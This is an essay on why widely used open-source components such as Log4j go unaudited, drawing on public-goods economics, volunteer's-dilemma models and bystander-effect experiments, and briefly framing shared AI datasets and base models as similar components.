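# Why Widely Used Shared Software Goes Unexamined, and Whether Shared AI Components Would Too

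## What it means for shared software to go unexamined

Programmers build modern software largely out of parts that other people wrote, which they call dependencies. A weather app may use one outside package to fetch data over an encrypted connection and another to draw the map, and each of those may use a dozen more. Many dependencies are open source, meaning that their authors publish the source code (the text that programmers write, as opposed to the instructions that a machine runs) and let anyone read, use and change it. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet*, the manual for a tool that checks outside code, lists 406 dependencies for the Firefox browser at the time of Mozilla's count, 357 for the Rust compiler and 310 for a program called wasmtime, with 107 packages common to all three.

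A shared component is a piece of software that many independent parties build on. Its downstream users are the people and organisations whose own products rely on it, and its maintainers are the people who accept changes to it and repair it. Log4j, for example, is a package that records what a program is doing. According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, volunteers maintain Log4j, and almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it by December 2021. The maintainers had no list of who used it, and many users did not know they were using it, because Log4j often sits several layers down inside other software.

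A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or run their own code on someone else's computer. In October 2026, two serious vulnerabilities came to light in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and many governments reacted at once. *PHP security alert* (The Indian Express, 2026) explained that they did so because a flaw in PHP can expose a great many of the sites that run on it, while a flaw in one website may affect only that site.

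Artificial intelligence has shared components too. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as texts or images, that developers use to train or test models. A base model is a trained model that others adapt into their own models and products. A derivative is a model made by training a base model further, compressing it or merging it with another.

### Reading each change, examining the whole

In a well-run project, maintainers do change review, which means they read proposed changes and accept or reject them. A whole-system audit is a planned examination of an entire component, including how its parts work together. A component can go through years of careful change review without ever being audited.

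Mozilla's tool keeps separate records for these two kinds of reading. A programmer records a "version" entry after reading a whole package and a "delta" entry after reading only the changes between two releases. In the manual's sample output, updating one package means reading 10 changed lines, while adopting an unfamiliar one means reading 2,033 lines.

In principle, though, reviews of successive changes can add up to an audit. If someone has examined release 1 and found it safe, and others have checked that each later change keeps the package safe, then by induction release 50 is safe too. Mozilla's "delta" entries rely on this reasoning, since whoever signs one certifies that the changes preserve the relevant properties. But the induction must start from a release that someone has examined in full, and each change must keep the whole package safe, which requires more than the new lines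 being correct.

A project can review every update to its shared software and still never examine the code it started with. When a project adopts Cargo Vet, the tool puts every outside package already in use on a list of exemptions and then reports success. Even if the programmers read every line of every update for the next five years, the code that was there on the first day, perhaps tens of thousands of lines, will still have had no reader. Mozilla acknowledges this in the manual, where it urges projects to shrink the list over time. It argues that reading changes on top of an unread base still protects against future attacks, such as a malicious update. That is a fair argument, but the protection is more limited than reviewing all the code would provide.

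The steps can also fail. A reviewer checks whether the changed lines do what their author intended. It is harder to check how those lines interact with a feature someone else added years ago, and there are many possible interactions. A component with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2) that might affect one another.

Something like this happened to Log4j. In July 2013 a community member submitted a feature that let Log4j do lookups through JNDI, a Java service that finds data by name, possibly on another machine. The project team reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July. Log4j could also carry out lookups that appeared in the messages it was recording, and such messages often contain text that strangers have typed. An attacker could therefore type a lookup that pointed to their own server, and Log4j would load code from that server and run it. An engineer at Alibaba reported the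 flaw on 24 November 2021, more than eight years after the review.

The Cyber Safety Review Board credited the Log4j project with clear roles for vetting, testing and approving new code. The developers told the Board that automated security testing would have missed the flaw, though an extensive code audit might have found it. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security side of JNDI could have caught it in 2013, but that the volunteers had no resources for one. An expert review of that single change could therefore have been enough, without an audit of the whole system.

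In 2016, two researchers showed at the Black Hat security conference how an attacker could run code through JNDI lookups. Someone auditing Log4j in 2017 could have started from that knowledge. Change review has no step that sends anyone back to code a project accepted three years earlier when a new kind of attack becomes known.

Reading on this scale is uncommon even at well-funded organizations. Mozilla writes that reading every line of outside code often "just doesn't happen", even at large companies. In its announcement of the tool, quoted in LWN's *Vetting the cargo*, Mozilla admitted that Firefox had almost 400 outside Rust packages and no efficient way to audit them systematically. PHP is widely used, but its 2024 external security audit was its first in several years, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

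### The many-eyes claim

The programmer Eric Raymond made a well-known argument in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) that nobody needs to plan the examination of shared software, because a large enough crowd will find the flaws anyway. Raymond compared two ways of making software. In the cathedral, a few experts work in seclusion and release rarely. In the bazaar, which he based on the development of the Linux operating system, anyone may join in and new releases come constantly.

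Raymond states the claim twice in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. The formal version is that with a large enough base of testers and fellow developers, almost every problem will quickly get a clear description, and the fix will be obvious to someone. The informal version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who began Linux.

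The reasoning depends on variety among users and developers. Each additional user strains the program in a slightly different way, and each additional developer brings slightly different tools, so every newcomer raises the chance that a bug which baffles most people will be easy for someone. Many people can also debug at the same time, because they need to talk to a coordinator but hardly at all to each other. And contributors select themselves, since they cared enough to use the software, learn how it works and attempt a repair. Torvalds objected to an early wording of the argument, and Raymond accepted his point that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

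Raymond counts ordinary users among the "eyeballs" because they run into bugs by using the program, but he says the effect is stronger when the users are also developers. The people he describes are "pounding on every single new release". Researchers have since tested whether popularity alone brings that kind of attention.

### A published audit as a public good

Economists call something a public good if it is non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting, and non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. *Addressing open source's free rider problem*, an article by the founder of an organisation that helps companies pay for open-source work, explains the second property by comparing open-source code with a fishery. It is hard to keep people from using either, but each fish someone catches leaves fewer for others, which doesn't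 happen when someone runs a program.

A published audit result has both properties. Once an auditor has posted a notice that she read release 1.2.3 in full and found four flaws, she cannot keep it from downstream users who paid her nothing, and another reader takes nothing away from the others. Mozilla's sharing scheme relies on this. When a project finds that a trusted party has audited the exact release it uses, it gains confidence "with no additional effort". In the manual's sample output, importing Mozilla's own records cuts an inspection from 2,033 lines to 17. If Firefox, wasmtime and the Rust compiler each audited the 107 packages they have in common, they would do 321 audits when 107 could be enough, provided that all three use the same releases.

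An audit is a public good only if it is published, because a company that keeps its report private can exclude everyone else from using it. But publishing the details of a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers, so the standard practice is to tell the maintainers privately and wait for the fix. Users who install the update then benefit even if they never see the report. An audit of release 1.2.3 also becomes less informative about the component as changes accumulate. And an audit is useful only to people who trust the auditor, which is why Mozilla's tool accepts audits only from organisations that a project has chosen by name.

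### Three states of mind with the same result

Public goods invite free riding, or benefiting from a good while leaving others to provide it. The philosopher Garrett Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, gives three conditions that together create the incentive to free ride. Each group member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member is likely to lose more by contributing than they gain in return, and one member's choice has little effect on how much the rest contribute. A small firm that uses a popular package can easily meet all three.

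A user of this kind knows that nobody has audited the package. She would be glad of an audit but is waiting for someone else to pay for it. Game theorists would call this a volunteer's dilemma, because one audit would serve everybody and each user would rather someone else did it. Telling her that the package is unaudited will change nothing, since she already knows. She will act if her incentives change, for example because a fund covers the cost or a law makes her answer for what she ships. Mozilla's explanation of why people do not ordinarily audit their dependencies, that "it is too much work", fits her well.

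Another user wrongly believes that someone has already examined the software. This belief need not be foolish. The Cyber Safety Review Board observed that organisations choose software from an established body such as the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, because its processes are mature and vetted. Those processes were real, but the user mistakenly infers that because a competent person read a change, a competent person examined the whole. Anyone who accepts the many-eyes claim can reach the same conclusion from the software's popularity alone. A public record that gives the date of the last audit, or states that there has been none, should prompt this user to act. She may well ignore a subsidy, because as far as she knows the work is done.

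A user may also know that nobody has examined the software, and not be calculating who should pay for the work, but feel little duty to do it because the job belongs equally to ten thousand others. Psychologists call this weaker sense of duty diffusion of responsibility, and use it to explain the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to act when others who could act are present. The remedy here should be to make a particular engineer responsible for each package. She then has no reason to feel that the job is everybody's, even if she has learned no new facts and is paid no more than before.

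Cullity distinguishes problems that arise from conflicting interests from problems that arise from missing information. The waiting user's problem is of the first kind and the mistaken user's is of the second. The second fit is loose, because Cullity's example is two people who want to meet and go to different churches, whereas the mistaken user is not trying to coordinate with anyone. Everyday descriptions tend to blur the distinction. *Addressing open source's free rider problem* quotes the writer Nadia Eghbal, who says that people use open-source resources without giving back, "figuring that somebody else will step in". The article calls Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption package OpenSSL, an extreme case of this. Eghbal's phrase could describe someone who is waiting for another to pay, or someone who feels no particular duty.

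These users are hard to tell apart by their response to a remedy. A fund that hires auditors directly will get the package audited whatever its users believed, so its success is weak evidence that they were waiting for money. Naming a responsible person usually brings a salary or a threat, which changes incentives too. Information alone is the cleanest test, because a notice that reads "no audit on record" leaves users' incentives unchanged. If people act on it, mistaken belief was part of the reason they hadn't acted before. Even then the effect may fade, since users who learn the truth can start waiting for others to act, like the rest.

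Some downstream users are in none of these states, because they do not know that they have the component. The proposed remedy is a software bill of materials, a list of everything inside a product. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already kept such lists, and none reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j.

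## Why each user leaves the audit to others: the economics

Suppose a whole-system audit of a popular package would cost $200,000, and each of its 100,000 downstream users would gain $50 from it, mostly through a smaller chance of a break-in. Economists decide whether a public good is worth its cost by comparing that cost with the total value to everyone who would benefit. Here the total is $5 million, 25 times the cost, so somebody ought to do the audit, but a user who paid for it alone would spend $200,000 to gain $50.

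If the users split the bill, each would pay $2 for something worth $50. But a user who keeps her $2 can still read the published report. She might reason, as Cullity sets out, that if enough other people pay, she gets the report for nothing, and if they don't, her $2 won't buy it. Either way she does better to keep the money, and when all 100,000 users reason like this, there is no audit. Cullity points out that although this is a free rider problem, nobody gets a free benefit, because the audit never happens. He also quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand people could not. Each of two neighbours knows that the project will fail without him, while each of a thousand looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest.

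By the same test, some audits aren't worth paying for. If the audit were worth only $1 to each user, its total value would be $100,000, less than its $200,000 cost. So the lack of an audit does not show that a package's users are free riding. For a small package with a few hundred users, an audit may not be worth the money.

### What one large user would buy

Some users have more to lose than others. A payments company that runs its whole business on the package might lose millions in a break-in, and so would pay for an audit whatever other users did. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group can get a public good if one member wants it enough to bear the whole cost, in which case the other members get it free.

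But the large user won't buy enough auditing. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian treats the reliability of a computer system as a public good. He shows that when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. That person stops when further work is no longer worth it to them, even if it would still be worth a great deal to the group.

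Some made-up numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose a package contains one serious flaw, a week of auditing costs $10,000, and each week halves the chance that the flaw remains. A hundred firms use the package, and each will lose $100,000 if the flaw remains. For a firm buying alone, the first week is worth $50,000, the second $25,000, the third $12,500 and the fourth only $6,250, so the firm stops after three weeks, with a one in eight chance that the flaw remains. No other firm will buy the fourth week, because it is worth only $6,250 to each of them too. But the hundred firms together stand to lose $10 million, so for the group it is worth buying nine weeks, which would cut the chance to one in 512.

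If another hundred such firms start using the package, the whole group will still buy only three weeks of auditing, although it now has twice as much to lose. Varian proves this in general for identical users. If one of the firms has $1 million at stake, it will buy six weeks and the rest will buy none. That doubles the auditing but still leaves it several weeks short of what the group needs. A package can therefore have a published audit, paid for by a large company, and still have had far too little auditing.

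The large user may also be able to avoid paying. Suppose one firm has $200,000 at stake and another has $100,000. The larger would buy four weeks of auditing if it expected the smaller to buy none. But if it can first announce, convincingly, that it will buy none, the smaller firm buys three weeks. The larger then bears an expected loss of $25,000, instead of paying $40,000 and still expecting to lose $12,500, and the package gets three weeks of auditing instead of four. A company known for never paying for outside code has more or less made that announcement. Varian finds that when people contribute in turn, reliability is never higher than when they all decide at once, and is sometimes lower.

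Varian also considers an attacker who works to make the system fail. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to what she has at stake, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If it is higher, the defender has to do all she can and the attacker keeps trying. Varian assumes a single defender. The comparison looks worse for the defence when many users share a component, because an attacker who finds a flaw can use it against all of them, while each user counts only her own loss. An attacker who could take $10 from each of 100,000 users would stand to gain $1 million.

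### When any one of several users could pay

Now suppose that many users are each large enough to find the audit worth buying alone. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this situation as a game. The audit costs c and is worth b to each of N users, where b is larger than c, and each user decides without knowing what the others will do.

The $50 user should refuse to buy the audit whatever the others do, but in Diekmann's game the best choice depends on the others. A user should buy the audit if nobody else will, and should not if somebody else will. One stable outcome is that a particular user buys and the rest don't. The users might settle on that if they could talk, or if one of them obviously stood out, but strangers in identical positions have no way to agree on who should buy. So game theorists look for a rule that all of them could follow and that nobody would gain by being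 the only one to break (a symmetric Nash equilibrium). In this game, the rule is for each user to buy the audit at random with a certain probability.

To find the probability, call a user's chance of abstaining q. If she buys the audit she ends up with b − c for certain. If she abstains she gets b, unless all the other N − 1 users abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Her expected gain from abstaining is therefore b × (1 − q^(N−1)). She will leave the matter to chance only if both choices are equally good, and setting them equal gives

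q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody buys the audit if all N users abstain, and the chance of that is q^N, or

(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose that the $200,000 audit is worth $2 million to each user, so that c/b is 0.1.

| Users who could buy the audit | Chance that a given user abstains | Chance that nobody buys it | Average number of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
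| 1,000 | 99.8% | about 10% | 2.3 |

As the group grows, each user becomes far less willing to act, but there are also more users who might act, and the two effects nearly cancel. Neglect becomes more likely in larger groups, but the chance that nobody acts is always c/b multiplied by q, and since q is less than 1, it stays below c/b. A million users would still leave the audit undone less than 10% of the time.

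The volunteer's dilemma, which people often cite to explain why nobody examines popular software, leaves an audit that costs $200,000 undone 90% of the time only if the audit is worth no more than about $222,000 to each user. So if a component has many users and almost certainly nobody will audit it, either the audit is worth less to each user than it costs, as with the $50 user, or the users have mistaken beliefs. For instance, a user who is wrongly 90% sure that somebody has already done the audit will value an audit worth $2 million at only $200,000.

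In the game with 1,000 users, two or more of them buy the same audit about two thirds of the time, yet people don't complain much about duplicate audits. Some duplication probably does happen in private, and Mozilla built its sharing scheme partly to avoid it. But if large companies were regularly paying for duplicate audits of the same packages and publishing the results, somebody would have noticed.

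In practice, several volunteers might not each have to do the full work. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) studies a version in which any number of people can volunteer but only one of them has to do the work. The chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group, but it starts lower. With c/b at 0.1, the same reasoning as above gives a chance of about 0.3% with two users, approaching 2.7% as the number grows, compared with a limit of 10% in Diekmann's version.

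### Volunteers in the laboratory

*Let George Do It*, a paper on the volunteer's dilemma, quotes Olson's claim that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of the best supply of a public good, and the less likely it is to get even a minimal amount. In Diekmann's model of the dilemma, larger groups are also more likely to end up with nothing, but most experiments with real people have not found this.

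Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of various sizes. People in larger groups volunteered less often, as the theory predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteers fell as groups got larger, while the theory predicts that it rises.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with an equilibrium that allows for noise, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes the worse one. Noise matters more in large groups. Suppose that 1% of people volunteer on impulse, whatever the incentives. In a group of three this makes little difference, but in a group of 1,000 the chance that nobody volunteers on impulse is less than one in 20,000. They also found that some people were much more willing to volunteer than others.

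*Yes, I'll do it* (2019) reports an experiment with groups of 3 to about 100 people who each played the game once. Individual volunteering did not simply fall as groups grew, and raising the cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) shows that if people dislike unknown odds to some degree, the chance that somebody acts may fall at first as a group grows but reaches certainty in larger groups, where some people always volunteer and others never do.

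These results are encouraging for small acts, such as reporting a bug one has run into, but they seem much less likely to apply to audits. Volunteering in a laboratory experiment costs a little money and takes no skill, so a few impulsive or generous people are enough. An audit can cost $200,000, which nobody spends on impulse, and most users of a package lack the skill to audit it themselves.

### Finding a flaw, repairing it and installing the repair

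So far I have treated auditing either as something one person does for everyone or as a number of weeks that anyone can add to. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that public goods combine people's efforts in different ways. The group's benefit depends on the sum of the contributions for a total-effort good, the smallest contribution for a weakest-link good, and the largest for a best-shot good. Varian illustrates this with the defence of a city. A wall is a total-effort good if its strength depends on the builders' combined work, and a weakest-link good if the enemy will come over at its lowest point. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, they are a best-shot good.

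People have little reason to free ride on a weakest-link good, because someone who slacks off lowers the result for himself too. They have much more reason to free ride on a best-shot good, because only the largest contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who moved in turn and strongly confirmed that free riding is least with weakest-link goods and greatest with best-shot goods. A user's incentive to leave an audit to others therefore depends on which kind of good the audit resembles.

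Finding a flaw resembles a best-shot good in that a second report of the same flaw adds nothing, but the chance that somebody finds it may depend on how many people look. If each of 100 readers has an independent 1% chance of spotting a flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. That makes finding flaws close to a total-effort good, which is what Raymond had in mind when he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

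Having 100 readers doesn't help if none of them has any chance of finding the flaw. To spot the Log4j flaw by reading, someone had to know both how Log4j treated the messages it recorded and what a JNDI lookup could load. A hundred people who each knew one of these things, and didn't talk to each other, could have read the code for years without seeing the problem. When a flaw involves several parts of a system, whether anyone finds it depends mostly on the most capable single examination. Whole-system audits are needed for these flaws, so I think the audit is closer to a best-shot good, which is the worst case for free riding. Finding ordinary bugs that show up in use is closer to a total-effort good.

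Writing a repair is a best-shot good too, since everybody can copy one good repair. But nobody else can install it on your server for you, so you can't free ride on that step, and most of the benefit is yours. People still put it off. *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (Sharma, 2023) reports that some time after the Log4j flaw became public, 30% of organisations had not begun to look for it in their systems.

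Installation becomes a weakest-link good when one user's neglect exposes others, for example when several companies share customer data and a thief needs to break into only one. Varian finds that if users' costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs.

A weakest-link problem also makes any single audit less valuable, because an attacker needs a flaw in only one of a product's packages. Suppose that a company's product relies on 300 outside packages, that each has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker in, and that a break-in would cost the company $10 million. The chance that at least one package has such a flaw is about 95%. A perfect audit of one package lowers that chance by about 0.05 percentage points, which is worth roughly $5,000. If the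 product relied on that package alone, the same audit would be worth $100,000. Auditing all 300 packages would remove the whole risk, but it would cost $60 million at $200,000 per audit.

So even a company with $10 million at stake can find that no single audit is worth buying. This partly explains why large users don't step in as often as Olson's argument would suggest. The calculation is crude, since attackers prefer popular packages and the real chances therefore surely differ from package to package. A company that knew which packages were riskiest would get much more for its money by auditing those.

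### The limited time of maintainers

Maintainers' time is scarce too, though I have so far considered only money for the audit. Sharma, a legal scholar, argues that open-source software is an impure public good, because only the code is non-rivalrous. Maintenance is more like road repair, which increases with traffic. As a project becomes popular, its maintainers receive more reports and proposed changes and have more code to review, but they don't automatically get more help.

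Sharma distinguishes two kinds of companies that use open source without contributing. The first kind would contribute if they could be sure of benefiting, which depends on enough others having contributed already. In the $200,000 example, a $2 contribution is worthless until the other $199,998 arrives. So there is a tipping point, and somebody has to risk going first. The second kind will never contribute because they assume someone else will. If Google uses the same project, they expect Google to pay, since it has more to lose.

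This second expectation is partly reasonable, because in Varian's model the user with the most at stake does pay. But Google would be paying for its own needs, so it has no reason to audit packages it doesn't use, or features of a shared package that matter only to hospitals. It will also stop when further auditing isn't worth it to Google.

Sharma adds two problems that the simple sum at the start of this section leaves out. One is that a flaw in software also harms people who never chose to use it. During the Log4j emergency, Quebec took thousands of government sites offline, including some related to higher education, and the students who needed them had no say in which logging package the province used. The sum should include the benefit to these people, so an audit may be worth buying even when it costs more than the benefit to all the users together.

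The other problem is that nobody knows the sum. The maker of an ordinary product can learn something from its price about how much people value it. Free software has no price, companies often keep no record of which packages they use, and a company that expects to be asked for money has a reason to understate how much it cares. Even a funder who wanted to pay for exactly the audits that pass the test would have trouble identifying them.

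I am less convinced by Sharma's claim that free riders overuse the supply of maintenance, so that open source suffers a tragedy of the commons. In the usual example of a commons, every extra cow eats some of the grass. A company that downloads a package and never contacts its maintainers doesn't help them, but it takes none of their time. Users who send in reports and requests do take time, and some of those reports are useful. Still, Sharma is right that maintainers' time is limited. This matters for audits, because if a report lists 50 flaws, the maintainers have to find time to deal with all of them.

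### Models in which larger crowds do better

Some economists doubt that free riding must get worse as the number of users grows. Sacks (2021), in *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods*, starts from the effort people spend installing free software, learning it and switching to it from something else. As contributors add more to a program, it becomes more useful but also harder to use, so at some point further additions make it worse. Sacks shows that for such goods, the gap between what people contribute and what would be best for everyone shrinks towards zero as the population becomes very large.

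Suppose each user's net benefit from a program is X − X²/2, where X is the total that everyone contributes. This benefit is greatest when X is 1. A person who contributes x bears a cost of x²/2. If N people each act in their own interest, the total is N/(N + 1). The best total for the group, counting everyone's costs and benefits, is N²/(N² + 1). With three people, these totals are 0.75 and 0.90. With 100 people, they are 0.990 and 0.9999. People still free ride, but the group needs only a limited total, and with many contributors each person's share is so small that it costs them almost nothing.

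Sacks sees this as some support for Linus's law. But the example is a poor guide to audits because it relies on two assumptions. The first is that very small contributions are useful and take almost no effort. That is roughly true of correcting a typo, but someone who reads 20 lines of a large program learns almost nothing about how its parts work together. The second is that, beyond some point, more of the good makes users worse off. This makes sense for features but much less for audits, since a thorough audit doesn't make a program harder to use.

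Sacks also allows for contributors who gain personally, for example by earning a reputation for skill. If these rewards depend on how much a person does compared with everyone else, contributors may compete for the largest share and produce more than is good for the group. If the software is also costly to use, any personal reward is enough to cause this overproduction in large populations. Sacks cites Stamelos and colleagues, who found that users tended to be less satisfied with larger components of open-source programs.

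This seems to make the audit problem worse. If people can build a reputation by adding features and get less credit for reading old code, a project can have too many features and too little examination. Each unnecessary feature also gives auditors more code to read.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, October 2026) offers another model, of who searches for flaws in open systems, which anyone can examine at no cost, and in closed systems, which take some expense to examine. Well-meaning searchers report the flaws they find so that someone can fix them, while ill-meaning searchers exploit them. Each searcher picks a system, and her chance of being first to find a flaw there rises with her skill relative to the others who picked it. Ill-meaning searchers tend to gain more from a discovery, since they can sell it or use it to extort money.

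In this game, each searcher decides whether the closed system is worth the extra cost of examining it. Suppose that cost is 10, and a discovery is worth 100 to an ill-meaning searcher and 20 to a well-meaning one. The ill-meaning searcher will choose the closed system if it raises his chance of being first by more than 10 percentage points, while the well-meaning searcher needs a gain of more than 50 points. So when the open system gets crowded, mostly ill-meaning searchers leave for the closed one. Park and Park prove that with enough searchers, and on certain assumptions about their rewards, well-meaning people are more likely to be first to find a flaw in an open system than in a closed one, and ill-meaning people are less likely to be.

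Park and Park argue that the number of searchers needn't be unrealistically large, because if an average of five people choose a system, the chance that nobody chooses it is under 0.7%. But a dull package that formats dates may not attract an average of five. Their model assumes that examining an open system costs nothing, so every searcher finds some system worth examining, and one that others have ignored is attractive because there is no competition. They note that their results still hold if examination is free for only some of the well-meaning searchers, as when people come across flaws by accident, but don't immediately extend to the case where everybody has to pay even a small cost. Auditing a whole system costs a lot even when the code is public, and a well-meaning searcher won't do it if it costs more than she can expect to gain, however little competition she has.

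The model also stops when someone finds a flaw, so it doesn't cover whether anybody repairs it. It takes the rewards of well-meaning searchers as given. Some work for reputation or out of duty, and others for bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. A user who funds a bounty on a shared component pays for something all the other users get for free.

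## The assumption that someone has already checked

When an audit is worth far more to each user than it costs, the volunteer's dilemma alone rarely prevents it. But the audit could still go undone if users falsely believe that somebody has already done it. Psychologists have studied a similar kind of inaction since the 1960s, mostly by staging emergencies and watching how bystanders respond.

### A seizure over an intercom

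Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, started from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times had reported that at least 38 people watched the attack from their apartments and that none of them phoned the police, an account that later researchers have questioned. Commentators blamed apathy, but Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses was itself part of the cause, for three reasons. When there are several witnesses, they share the duty to help. They also share any blame for not helping. And a witness who can't see how the others are reacting may think that "somebody else must be doing something".

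To test this, Darley and Latané had each student sit alone in a small room and discuss the problems of college life over an intercom with what she thought were other students. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. The student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané timed how long she took to leave the room and report the seizure, for up to six minutes.

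| Listeners, including the student | Students who reported it before the fit ended | Time to respond | Chance that at least one listener would have reported it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from their paper. If each of n listeners acts independently with probability P, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With five listeners, that is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. So each student was much less likely to help when she thought others were listening, but by the end of the fit the victim's chance of getting help was about the same with one listener as with five.

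Help did come more slowly when there were more listeners. After 45 seconds, the victim had about an even chance of help from a lone listener and no chance of help from five. Even so, 62% of the students who thought there were five listeners eventually reported the seizure, and at that rate the chance that none of the five would report it is under 1%. The groups were small, with 13 students in each of the top and bottom rows of the table and 26 in the middle one.

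The experiment doesn't separate the three reasons. A student who thinks helping isn't only her job and a student who thinks someone has already gone for help both stay in their chairs. The first shows diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense, while the second is mistaken about the facts. Darley and Latané call the whole effect "diffusion of responsibility", which covers both.

### Taking other people's calm as a sign

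People may also do nothing because nobody else seems worried. Each privately wonders whether something is wrong, sees the others sitting calmly, and concludes that it can't be serious. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It couldn't happen over the intercom, because the listeners couldn't see each other.

It could happen in another experiment that the same two psychologists published in 1968. Macmillan's psychology textbook describes people filling in questionnaires in a waiting room when smoke began to come through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% told the experimenters. When people waited in groups of three, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even after it had filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

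If three people each had an independent 75% chance of acting, at least one would act 98% of the time. Someone acted in only 38% of the groups, so a group of three did much worse than one person alone. Eight groups is a small sample, but the contrast with the seizure experiment makes sense. Extra listeners on the intercom made up for each other's hesitation, while people in the smoky room reassured each other, and having more of them didn't help.

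Something like this can happen with software. An engineer who wonders whether a package is safe sees that 500 companies use it without complaint, and takes that as 500 favourable opinions. But if three of those companies examined the package and the other 497 chose it because others had, she has only three opinions. She thinks there is nothing to find, rather than that checking is somebody else's job. Making her personally responsible for the package might not help much, because she could still sign it off based on the 500 companies unless she learned how few of them had examined it.

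*Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* reports a survey that measured both mechanisms. In it, 806 people in Spain imagined being the only witness to a man's violence against his partner, and 752 imagined being one of several. Those who imagined other witnesses rated their own responsibility lower (5.14 against 5.45) and the violence as less severe (6.34 against 6.53). Imagining other witnesses explained only about 1% of the variation in each rating, and the two groups did not differ significantly in what they said they would do.

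### How much of this carries over to code

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined results from more than 7,700 participants. Across 105 separate estimates, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. This roughly means that if half of people would help when alone, about 36% would help with others present. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when an attacker was present, when helping carried a physical risk and when the bystanders knew each other.

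In an earlier experiment by Fischer, the presence of another person reduced helping much less when the situation was more dangerous. The British Psychological Society reports that participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. A likely explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and have less doubt about it.

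By this reasoning the effect should be strong in software, where an unread package looks harmless and its users are mostly strangers. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, likewise write that the effect is most common in ambiguous situations without physical danger. But the evidence comes from a different kind of event, since nobody is visibly in trouble when a package goes unread. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* notes that Fischer's team included only studies of emergencies in which a victim faced immediate danger.

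This matters because people decide to help in a particular order. In a standard model that Ng and Clifton describe, a witness has to notice the event, realise that someone may need help, accept that it is her responsibility, judge that she is able to help, and then decide to act. Ambiguity can stop her at the second step, and diffusion of responsibility at the third. But a silent flaw gives most users nothing to notice, so they never reach the question of whose job it is. The bystander research applies more directly to an engineer who has come across some odd code and is wondering whether to say so.

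Ng and Clifton's own model describes this kind of hesitation. A witness weighs the pride she will feel if people welcome what she does against her embarrassment if anyone disapproves. Suppose each onlooker has a 12% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is then 32% with three onlookers and 40% with four. Someone who minds embarrassment twice as much as she enjoys pride will act only if that chance is below one in three, so she will speak up in front of three people but not four. Reporting a suspicion on the public page of a famous project means speaking in front of thousands. This could explain why some people don't report what they have found, but it can't explain why people don't read the code, which they can do in private.

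The effect also depends on what a bystander would have to do. In *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, the presence of others made people less willing to run for help or fetch a defibrillator, a device that can restart a heart. It didn't affect their willingness to use the device, which was low either way. In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were less inclined to call the police or help the victim when there were other witnesses, but no less inclined to ask other people for help. Auditing a package is more like using the defibrillator, because most users couldn't do it even if they were the package's only user. The presence of other users therefore can't deter many of them.

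The defibrillator study also found people less willing to help when they could see someone more competent. Package users may hold back for the same reason, since almost any of them can think of a company with better security staff. Darley and Latané saw no sign of this effect. Five of their students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in emergency wards, and all five reported the seizure before it ended. But the sample was tiny, and reporting a seizure takes no medical skill.

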